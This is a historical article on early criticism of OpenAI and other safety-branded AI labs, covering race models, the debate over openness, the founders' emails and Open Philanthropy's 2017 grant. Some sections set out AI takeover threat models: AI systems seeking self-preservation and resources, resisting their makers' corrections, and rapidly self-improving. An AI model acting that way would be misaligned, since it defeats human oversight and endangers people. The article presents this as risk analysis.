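# Early doubts in the existential-risk community about safety-branded AGI labs, 2015–2021

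## The community, the laboratories and the argument about races

Between 2015 and 2021, some people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity argued that certain safety-branded labs were bringing the danger closer. A safety-branded lab builds frontier AI (the most capable systems of its day) and offers safety as a reason for doing so. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in December 2015, drew most of the criticism, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, drew some. The critics mostly shared the founders' view of what could go wrong, but disagreed with them about whether one more laboratory would help. Their complaint is older than the word "safetywashing", which dates from 2022.

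### Who was worried, and about what

The existential-risk community consists of rationalists, effective altruists and affiliated researchers who treat advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In 2015 many rationalists met on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and some had concluded that preventing extinction was the top priority.

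Two institutes did most of the research. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Yudkowsky and two others founded the older one in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI itself. The idea that people worried about AI should be the first to build such an AI was therefore present at the community's beginning, though MIRI had long since turned to research on reducing the risk. The other, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), dates from 2005. Its co-founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *2015 in review* (Malo, 2016), a report on MIRI's year, attributes much of the growth in interest to that book and a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a newer safety organisation.

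Spending on AI safety was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts it at about $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it by MIRI and FHI, and about $3.3 million in 2015. At this scale, small donors mattered. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) thanked 263 people for giving $631,957, or roughly $2,400 each. A few rich technologists gave far more. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Popular Science's 2018 profile of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, reports that Tallinn gave MIRI more than $600,000 and that the foundation of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $1.6 million. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, about three times what the whole field spent that year.

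These people feared a badly directed AGI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* sets out the computer scientist's two-part account of the problem. First, the goals people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Second, any sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom's well-known illustration of how this could cause harm without malice is a machine whose only aim is to make paper clips, for which human bodies are raw material.

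Many in the community also argued that AI could advance very quickly. An AI that could improve its own design might use each improvement to make the next one. Tallinn (2018), in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, said this "recursive self-improvement" was the main idea that had won him over. In its extreme form, it leads to a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to superhuman AI too fast for people to correct mistakes along the way. If that happens, alignment has to work the first time, so it must be ready before AGI is.

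The community distinguished alignment work from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful as opposed to safer, and held that capabilities research uses up the time available for alignment. How much that matters depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knew. Speaking for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, Dewey (2017) described in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* how some AI researchers expected the problem to disappear in the ordinary course of making systems useful, while others saw many open problems that no one knew how to approach. Researchers in the first group had little reason to mind faster progress.

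### DeepMind

Before OpenAI, the leading laboratory with AGI as its declared aim was DeepMind, in London, which came partly out of this same community. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010. That August Hassabis spoke about building AGI at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel funded. His main reason was to get a minute with Thiel, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. *Ego, fear and money*, a history of the AI companies by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) for *The New York Times*, reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Tallinn and Musk invested later.

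In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn gave his reason for investing: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." If somebody was going to finance AGI, he thought it better that the investor be afraid of it. Versions of this argument recurred over the next decade, though by the time of the interview he thought the strategy had failed. The founders reasoned similarly. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, and Suleyman saw no contradiction in building a technology while trying to limit its harms. In 2011, Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He also warned that an arms race might follow if companies and governments became alarmed late and in secret.

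Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million, according to Metz and colleagues, or $600 million, according to Hodson. Either figure is more than 300 times what the safety field spent that year. As conditions of the sale, the founders required that DeepMind's technology not be used for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept the conditions. Hodson describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI. That would be a serious legal constraint on Google, but Hodson's account relies on an anonymous source, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. The board first met on 14 August 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

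Hassabis hoped for something bigger than a board, a "singleton" scenario in which the best scientists would gather in one secluded project and build superintelligence together, with nobody to race against. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby's description of this scenario. Mallaby writes that believers in the plan saw the founding of OpenAI as the Fall.

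### A model of the race

The community already had a formal argument for why a second laboratory could be harmful even if its founders were as worried as the first one's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report, modelled a race in which developers give up safety work for speed because a rival might finish first.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

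Suppose team A has capability 0.6 and team B has 0.5. If A were alone, it could choose a safety level of *s* = 1, with no chance of disaster, because it would have nobody to lose to. Suppose instead that A competes with B and chooses *s* = 0.4, for a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. B can then win only with a safety level below 0.3. The chance of disaster is 0.6 if A wins and above 0.7 if B wins.

Whether B would do this depends on the enmity *e* between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues count a team's own success as worth 1 to it, a disaster as 0, and a rival's success as 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, B regards A's success as no better than a disaster, so it will accept any chance of winning and undercuts A's safety. A cuts its own safety in reply, and this continues until A is down to 0.1, where B would need negative safety to get ahead. At *e* = 0.25, if A keeps its safety at 0.4, A's win is worth 0.4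 × 0.75 = 0.3 to B. B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win, which would gain it no more than that, so it does not undercut A.

Whenever all the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team (or 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1). The last column below adds a third team, C, whose capability of 0.58 shrinks the lead from 0.1 to 0.02.

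| Enmity *e* | A's safety against B | Chance of disaster, A and B | Chance of disaster after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

C does this damage because its capability is only slightly below the leader's. If C had capability 0.3, nothing would change. If it had 0.9, it would lead the field by 0.3, and at *e* = 1 the chance of disaster would *fall* from 0.9 to 0.7. The same formula therefore offers some support to a founder who expects to pull far ahead of everyone.

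In the paper, each team independently draws a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

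This gets worse when all capabilities are public, where the same settings give 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A team that knows it is weak or has a close rival has a reason to gamble that it would lack if it didn't know. Extra teams hurt in the public case because they shrink the best team's average lead over the second, from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five.

The short version of the argument ("more labs, more risk") leaves out an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the outcome safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formula gives about a 2% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

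How far the model applies to real laboratories depends on its assumptions, some of which are strong. One is that the first AI settles everything, which is natural if a hard takeoff is coming but much less so if AI improves gradually and people can repair mistakes. Another is that each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. Dewey defended the general idea, arguing that resources used to make systems safer are not available for racing, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* pointed out that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world. A third is that all teams have the same preferences, so the model cannot represent a laboratory that cares more about avoiding disaster than its rivals do, which is how the safety-branded labs described themselves.

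The model describes how careful the winner will be, but not when it will win. Anyone who says that a new laboratory makes AGI arrive *sooner* is also claiming that competition brings in money and effort that would otherwise have come later or never, and that claim needs its own evidence.

The basic worry has lasted. At an event in June 2026, Hassabis was still talking about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

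### Four charges

The doubts of 2015–2021 were of several kinds, and people often voiced more than one at once. Four charges cover most of them.

The racing charge is that a new laboratory adds a competitor and so speeds everyone up. Assessing it requires estimating what would have happened without the laboratory, grant or hire. A defender can reply that the race was already under way, or that a less careful group would have taken the new laboratory's place.

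The diffusion charge is that publishing methods helps less careful developers. In the example above, if A's published work lifted B's capability from 0.5 to 0.58, the lead would shrink exactly as it did when C arrived. Armstrong and colleagues' result about knowledge concerns knowing who is ahead rather than knowing methods, and they list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. The paper therefore offers arguments both for and against openness.

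The diversion charge is that a laboratory draws money, talent and attention away from alignment work. The field spent $3.3 million in 2015, so a few people changing jobs could make a visible difference. But a rich laboratory might also hire people for alignment who would never have joined a small nonprofit, in which case it is unclear whether the laboratory helps or hurts alignment work overall.

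The endorsement charge is that a safety label, or support from people concerned with safety, gives capabilities work undeserved credit. This charge can be true even if the other three are false. A laboratory might have no effect on how fast its rivals move and still attract recruits or donors who wrongly believe that working there or funding it reduces the risk.

None of the four charges requires bad faith. In the race model, every team wants to avoid a disaster and nobody deceives anybody. The danger comes from each team's sensible response to the others. Tallinn made the racing charge against Anthropic, a company he was financing. He told Semafor that when he led its first large investment round, he thought it was great to have a laboratory focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation".

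## The launch of OpenAI as an open laboratory, December 2015

OpenAI's founders announced the lab on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would give its research away. They saw openness as a safety measure, because nobody could use powerful AI to dominate the rest if everybody had it. Six days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, replied that giving AI to everybody was the dangerous part of the plan.

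### What the founders planned and promised

The plan grew out of a belief that nobody could stop AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong.

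Google had owned DeepMind for more than a year, so Altman was proposing to overtake the leading laboratory. He argued that AI is coming anyway, so what matters is who builds it first. This is the usual defence against the charge of racing, and he gave it before anyone had made the charge. The defence doesn't depend on openness, and Altman did not mention publishing anything.

In private, the founders expected from the start to withhold some things. On 24 June Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious, and there would be ongoing discussion of which work to open-source and which to withhold. Musk replied, "Agree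 on all". In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

The founders also worried about looking small. Musk told Greg Brockman, the future chief technology officer, that $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. OpenAI (2015) gave the $1 billion figure in its announcement and said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

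The founders wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. They said human-level AI might bring enormous benefits, or enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", and they wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They did not describe any research on safety.

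The two draft announcements that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December both promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". The version that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced for the Future of Life Institute on launch day has AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording. "Safely" was the only limit on distribution in the announcement. OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely". Alexander's quotation of 17 December also lacks the word, so OpenAI may have cut it within days, or Alexander may have quoted loosely.

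In interviews, the founders hardly mentioned limits. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few and that OpenAI would be "very focused on safety" (reprinted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*). Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". When Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He said that if a single AI far more powerful than anything else went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, nothing could counteract it. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders compared a few AI systems under corporate control with many independent ones,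 and chose the many for this reason.

In most of this reasoning, AI is a tool with an owner, and the danger is that it will have the wrong owner or only one. The existential-risk community worried more about an AI that no owner could control.

### A friendly welcome

MIRI, the community's oldest research institute, responded warmly on the day of the launch. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, called OpenAI the biggest news of an eventful month. He had talked with Altman and Brockman while they assembled the team. He looked forward to collaborating with OpenAI and was optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research".

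In November 2021 Soares struck out that sentence and explained why. He recalled that his real feelings in 2015 had been "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", and that he had written only from the optimism. Readers could also take the sentence to mean that he hoped OpenAI would work on both capabilities and alignment. He had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation, and that he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment work as well.

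Memory is unreliable over six years, and many of Soares's colleagues were openly critical of OpenAI by 2021, which may have influenced the recollection. Still, MIRI's public friendliness in 2015 is weak evidence of what its staff thought. It is better evidence for the endorsement charge, because anyone deciding in December 2015 whether to work for OpenAI could read about the best-known alignment institute's hopes but not its reservations.

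The Future of Life Institute, which Musk also funded, published the launch announcement and reprinted Alexander's critical essay, *Should AI Be Open?* Outside the community, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked in MIT Technology Review (2015) who would get to define a good outcome for humanity, and doubted that removing the profit motive would be enough to prevent harm. Lin questioned the founders' right to choose for everyone else, while Alexander was willing to assume they had good values and still thought the plan could kill everybody.

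### Alexander's objection

Alexander's reply, *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex, opens with a parable. In 1920 some far-sighted members of the elite fear that the first nation with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They start their own research project and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one nation to corner. So they keep going until their physicists find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. It has one drawback: a bomb that isn't built exactly right will usually go off on the workbench and destroy the hemisphere. Satisfied that no nation can now monopolise the bomb, the elites send instructions to every household in the world. Within a week both hemispheres are gone. (Alexander could not have known that Altman had pitched OpenAI to Musk as a Manhattan Project.)

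The elites in the story solve the problem of monopoly but forget about accidents. Alexander thought Levy, Musk and Altman had done the same when they discussed who would "use" a superhuman AI. He wrote that if Dr. Evil could use one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody had managed to control it at all.

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Since testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The community had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, whose team would then have time to spare. But if Dr. Good's team works out the basic principles, holds off on building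 anything dangerous, and publishes what it has, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them, and Dr. Good loses his head start. In Alexander's summary, openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace.

Much of the essay defends two premises, the first of which is a hard takeoff. Alexander imagined an AI that was as clever as a cow on 1 January and was building a ring around the sun a month later. His evidence came mostly from evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. He inferred that most of the design work might be needed to reach human level, and that going further might only require adding more simulated neurons. The analogy makes a sudden jump easier to believe, but it gives little evidence of how quickly engineers would cover the same range.

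The second premise is that AI is hard to control. Google Maps has a simple task and excellent engineers, yet it sometimes directed people to drive off cliffs. Google could patch it, but an AI more capable than its makers might not accept a patch, because it would be pursuing the goal it had rather than the one they intended. Testing a system about as intelligent as a cow would help only if the results still held once the system became superhuman.

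Taking the two premises separately shows how much each contributes:

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Openness prevents a monopoly at little risk | People can find faults in weak systems and repair them, but careful developers may not get the time they need |
| **Hard takeoff** | The first person to run the published design gains overwhelming power, and may be Dr. Evil | The most careless person to run the published design causes the disaster |

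Alexander discussed three of these cases and conceded that OpenAI's model made the most sense in the top left. He thought openness was a mistake in both of the bottom cases. If AIs could become stronger than the American military very quickly and still behave well, he argued, people would have to worry about Dr. Evil and should not be giving him their research. His objection therefore depends more on a hard takeoff than on the control problem. A hard takeoff would remove the period in which many people could own comparable AIs and hold each other in check, and OpenAI's approach would lose its benefit without that period.

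Alexander said little about the top-right case, in which progress is slow and control is hard. A careless developer's first accidents would then probably be survivable, and wide access would let more people notice what had gone wrong. But competition could still push everyone to skip the harder repairs. Alexander's parable can't settle whether openness would be right in such a world, because in the parable no one recovers from the first accident.

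AI has since improved through a long series of systems, over years instead of in one month, which fits the top row better. The bottom row is still possible. Altman and Pachocki (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026) expect AI that does AI research to become the main influence on the pace of progress within a few years. That kind of feedback is the usual reason for predicting a hard takeoff.

The parable also depends on an assumption Alexander did not defend, that the instructions are enough. Anyone can find an old Ford engine, but if advanced AI needs enormous computers, most people who download the plans cannot use them. In February 2016 OpenAI's leaders held a view fairly close to Alexander's assumption. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produced these, and that massive computing clusters mattered less. On that view, a laboratory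 that published its ideas gave away its most valuable asset. By October 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", in an email listed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). If building the strongest AI costs that much, publication helps rich rivals far more than a careless amateur.

Alexander also questioned how bad an AI monopoly would be. He noted that competitors had overtaken Microsoft despite its dominance of personal computing, and that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. If a company's AI became unbeatable before any government noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, and OpenAI's plan would fail for the reasons already given. He thought that even a world takeover by Google under its co-founder Larry Page would be much less bad than extinction.

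Musk's fear of Page was different. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes a later interview in which Musk said that OpenAI existed because Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough. In Alexander's terms, Musk thought the likely winner was a Dr. Amoral. That is a decent reason to want another laboratory in front, but not for that laboratory to publish its methods, since Google could read them too.

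### A race already under way?

Alexander ended the essay by asking why Musk, Altman and Peter Thiel, who were worried about AI and knew the arguments, would back this plan. His biggest hope was that they were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't, but he feared that they had given up on a careful approach. People in the field had told him that competition was heating up, with various Dr. Amorals moving faster than anyone had expected. This made OpenAI look to him like "an act of desperation", a gamble by a Dr. Good who could no longer keep up and stay careful. Alexander hoped that its leaders at least had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. They had planned one, in the bylaws that Altman described to Musk in November.

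The founders' emails fit this reading fairly well. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that the founding team, whose offers had been $175,000, got $100,000 more the day after the launch. Musk told the new staff they were badly outgunned. In February 2016 he wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

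The emails don't show whether OpenAI joined a race or started one. The same commenter on LessWrong argues that DeepMind had no real competition before the launch, and that Musk's intervention dramatically heated up the race for AGI. But large companies were already bidding for the same researchers. Brockman's notes from February 2016 put one Facebook engineer's pay at $800,000 a year, much of it in stock. Companies can hire researchers to improve their products without racing to AGI, so both descriptions may be true. The pay rises are direct evidence that OpenAI's arrival made talent more expensive within a day, but nobody could have worked out from them how much sooner, if at all, AGI would arrive.

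### Hassabis, Sutskever and "Yup"

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk about OpenAI, whose leaders he had seen praising open-source AI in interviews. He wrote that he assumed Musk realised this was no "panacea" for the safety problem, and that there were good arguments that the approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments. Earlier releases of the email hid Hassabis's name, but the copy from the lawsuit that Internal Tech Emails published shows it.

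Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes. Sutskever replied less than an hour later and did not dispute the essay. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, and the thread contains no answer to Hassabis.

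Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Altman's emails of June and November had already allowed for secrecy, so the founders had not suddenly changed their minds. They did not completely hide the reservation either. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI might later choose not to share a potentially dangerous technology straight away. But the public slogan was much stronger than the private policy, and by Sutskever's account the openness was useful because it attracted researchers. Some of those researchers presumably believed the slogan.

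Hassabis had a competitive interest in OpenAI following his advice. DeepMind was ahead, so it had the most to lose if published research allowed others to catch up. OpenAI was also competing for DeepMind's staff, and the freedom to publish was one of its attractions, so following the advice would have made it harder for OpenAI to recruit. The single secluded project that Hassabis hoped for would also have left no room for OpenAI.

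Hassabis's interest in protecting DeepMind does not make his argument wrong. Alexander, who had no laboratory to protect, had made it first, and Sutskever accepted its logic even though it counted against OpenAI's public position. The interest matters more for what Hassabis left out, because he made the diffusion charge against open-sourcing but did not ask whether the world needed a second AGI laboratory, a question that would also have applied to DeepMind.

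### Bostrom on openness

Sutskever planned for OpenAI to be open at first and closed later. Nick Bostrom considered that option in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the first academic paper he knew of on the subject. He took openness to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published a great deal, so OpenAI differed from them in degree.

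In the short term he thought openness was mostly good. Copying code and ideas costs almost nothing, so publication lets more people use them. He was less certain about the effect over a somewhat longer period. Firms may invest less in discoveries they can't keep to themselves, but open laboratories hire more easily because researchers build their reputations by publishing. His best guess was that a laboratory that published its basic research for charitable reasons would speed up AI development. He welcomed this for ordinary applications such as self-driving cars, noting that 1.2 million people die on the roads each year.

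For Bostrom, the long term posed different problems. He divided them into the control problem, another name for alignment, and the political problem of getting the people with power over advanced AI to use it for the common good. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare, and safety research would gain less from greater openness than other research because it was already fairly open. But he expected more openness to have only a modest effect on when advanced AI arrived, so he did not think speed was the main issue.

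His chief worry was that openness would leave developers closer together at the end of the race. If they all have the same algorithms, only differences in computing power and data separate them. If the final safety work takes six months and can't begin until the rest of the AI is finished, a developer with a year's lead can stop to do it, but one with a month's lead must skip it or let somebody else go first. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, since only a developer with a large lead can use it without being overtaken.

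More competitors also means a greater chance that one of them is reckless. If each developer near the front had an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one was willing would be 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. These numbers are illustrative and not Bostrom's.

Bostrom also responded to Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain one another. Competition among large numbers of modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them, and competition among large numbers of AIs might not protect people either. Open development might even make the AIs alike, because laboratories that used the same code would also inherit its flaws. If one AI failed, those meant to contain it could fail in the same way.

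Bostrom also saw considerable advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, as OpenAI's founders had argued. Outsiders who can examine a system may see dangers that its makers miss. This matters more for safety than for performance, because a developer soon finds out if an AI doesn't work but can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model. Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about a laboratory's goals and governance, but had doubts about sharing code and science.

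Bostrom reasoned that if dangerous AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will have spread by then anyway, so early openness adds little risk. A project could publish at first and close when the danger came near, as Sutskever had proposed in January. But Bostrom argued that one of the main reasons for being open is to assure others that they will share in the results, and that a policy a laboratory can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment". If OpenAI kept the option of closing, it could avoid the disaster Alexander described, but it could not also ask people to treat its openness as protection against a monopoly.

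Bostrom thanked Hassabis and DeepMind's two other founders for comments on the paper, but none of OpenAI's founders. The paper therefore calls for the same caution as Hassabis's email, though its conclusions are more mixed than they would need to be if it had been written to suit DeepMind. The argument that the leading lab should keep its lead serves that lab's interests, and the lead makes the world safer only if the lab uses it to work on safety.

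### What became of openness

OpenAI did withdraw the promise. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. Those for 2016 and 2017 contain the sentence "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The sentence was gone by the filing for 2020. The filing for 2024 also dropped the word "safely", leaving a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

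The older argument about power has lasted better. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki still wrote that the future is safer if many people hold power, and set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". This is close to what Sutskever said the "Open" meant. People get to use the product, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the science behind it. Such access spreads the benefits but leaves users dependent on the company that runs the system, so it is a weaker safeguard against concentrated power than the freely available AI Altman described to Levy.

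OpenAI's move away from openness answered most of the objection that publishing would spread its methods to careless developers, who can't download unpublished work. Some knowledge still escapes, because researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs, and an impressive product shows competitors what is possible. In Bostrom's analysis, secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the work.

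Becoming less open did not answer the charge that OpenAI was fueling a race to AGI. A closed OpenAI still competed with DeepMind to hire researchers and build AGI first, and it had lost part of its original justification. In December 2015 the founders could say that they were adding a different kind of laboratory, one whose discoveries would belong to everybody. Without that, the case for OpenAI was much closer to the one in Altman's email of May 2015, that somebody was going to build AGI and it had better not be Google. That argument works only if OpenAI would be more careful than DeepMind, whose founders had also believed that they were the right people to go first.

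## Open Philanthropy's 30 million dollar grant to OpenAI, 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that shared the community's worries about AI, gave OpenAI $30 million to try to gain a say in how careful the lab would be. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The next month Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger, published two essays against the deal. One argued that OpenAI was making the world more dangerous. The other argued that the $30 million was the smaller part of what Open Philanthropy had given up.

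### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on its website that OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it liked. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of the policy problems advanced AI might bring, and high-quality basic research.

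OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few industry groups openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The group also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Open Philanthropy judged, largely on the views of its technical advisers, that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It expected such laboratories to matter greatly for safety research, especially if industry pulled ahead of universities. It also expected their interest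 in AI risk to make the subject more respectable among researchers elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy made such a large grant because it thought that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, and expected a place inside a leading laboratory to be useful in many more possible futures than a grant for one line of research.

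This is a reasonable argument for having influence at OpenAI. But Open Philanthropy's explanation does not discuss critics' main concern, which was that $30 million might help OpenAI build dangerous AI sooner.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's launch message about distributing AI broadly, and its grant write-up listed Scott Alexander's essay among its sources. It thought broad distribution might reduce risk, or might increase it if, for example, some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to this view, and by March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It still expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions, and it counted this in the grant's favour because it would give them something to discuss.

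Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years if it was considering a renewal. It would then ask whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing the risk, "and/or" whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. The second criterion makes the test easy to pass, because OpenAI could be doing harm overall and still qualify if Karnofsky was making it less harmful. His own staff would judge his influence.

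### The housemates

The explanation ends with a disclosure. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic.)

Open Philanthropy relied on technical advisers to identify the leading laboratories, and at least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI. It did not say which advisers it had asked. OpenAI's position in 2017 was strong enough that advisers with no connection to it might well have agreed that it was a leading laboratory, but readers could not check this.

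Sarah Constantin, a writer in the rationalist community, commented on Hoffman's first essay that the grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She did not object to friends working together, and she thought friendship could reasonably suggest whom to consider for a job or a grant. But she thought some impersonal test should then decide, and she could not find one here. Open Philanthropy had not compared OpenAI with the other organisations and researchers working on AI safety. She also pointed out that if a funder backs a group in order to improve it, all the improvement happens in private, so the public can't tell whether the money did any good.

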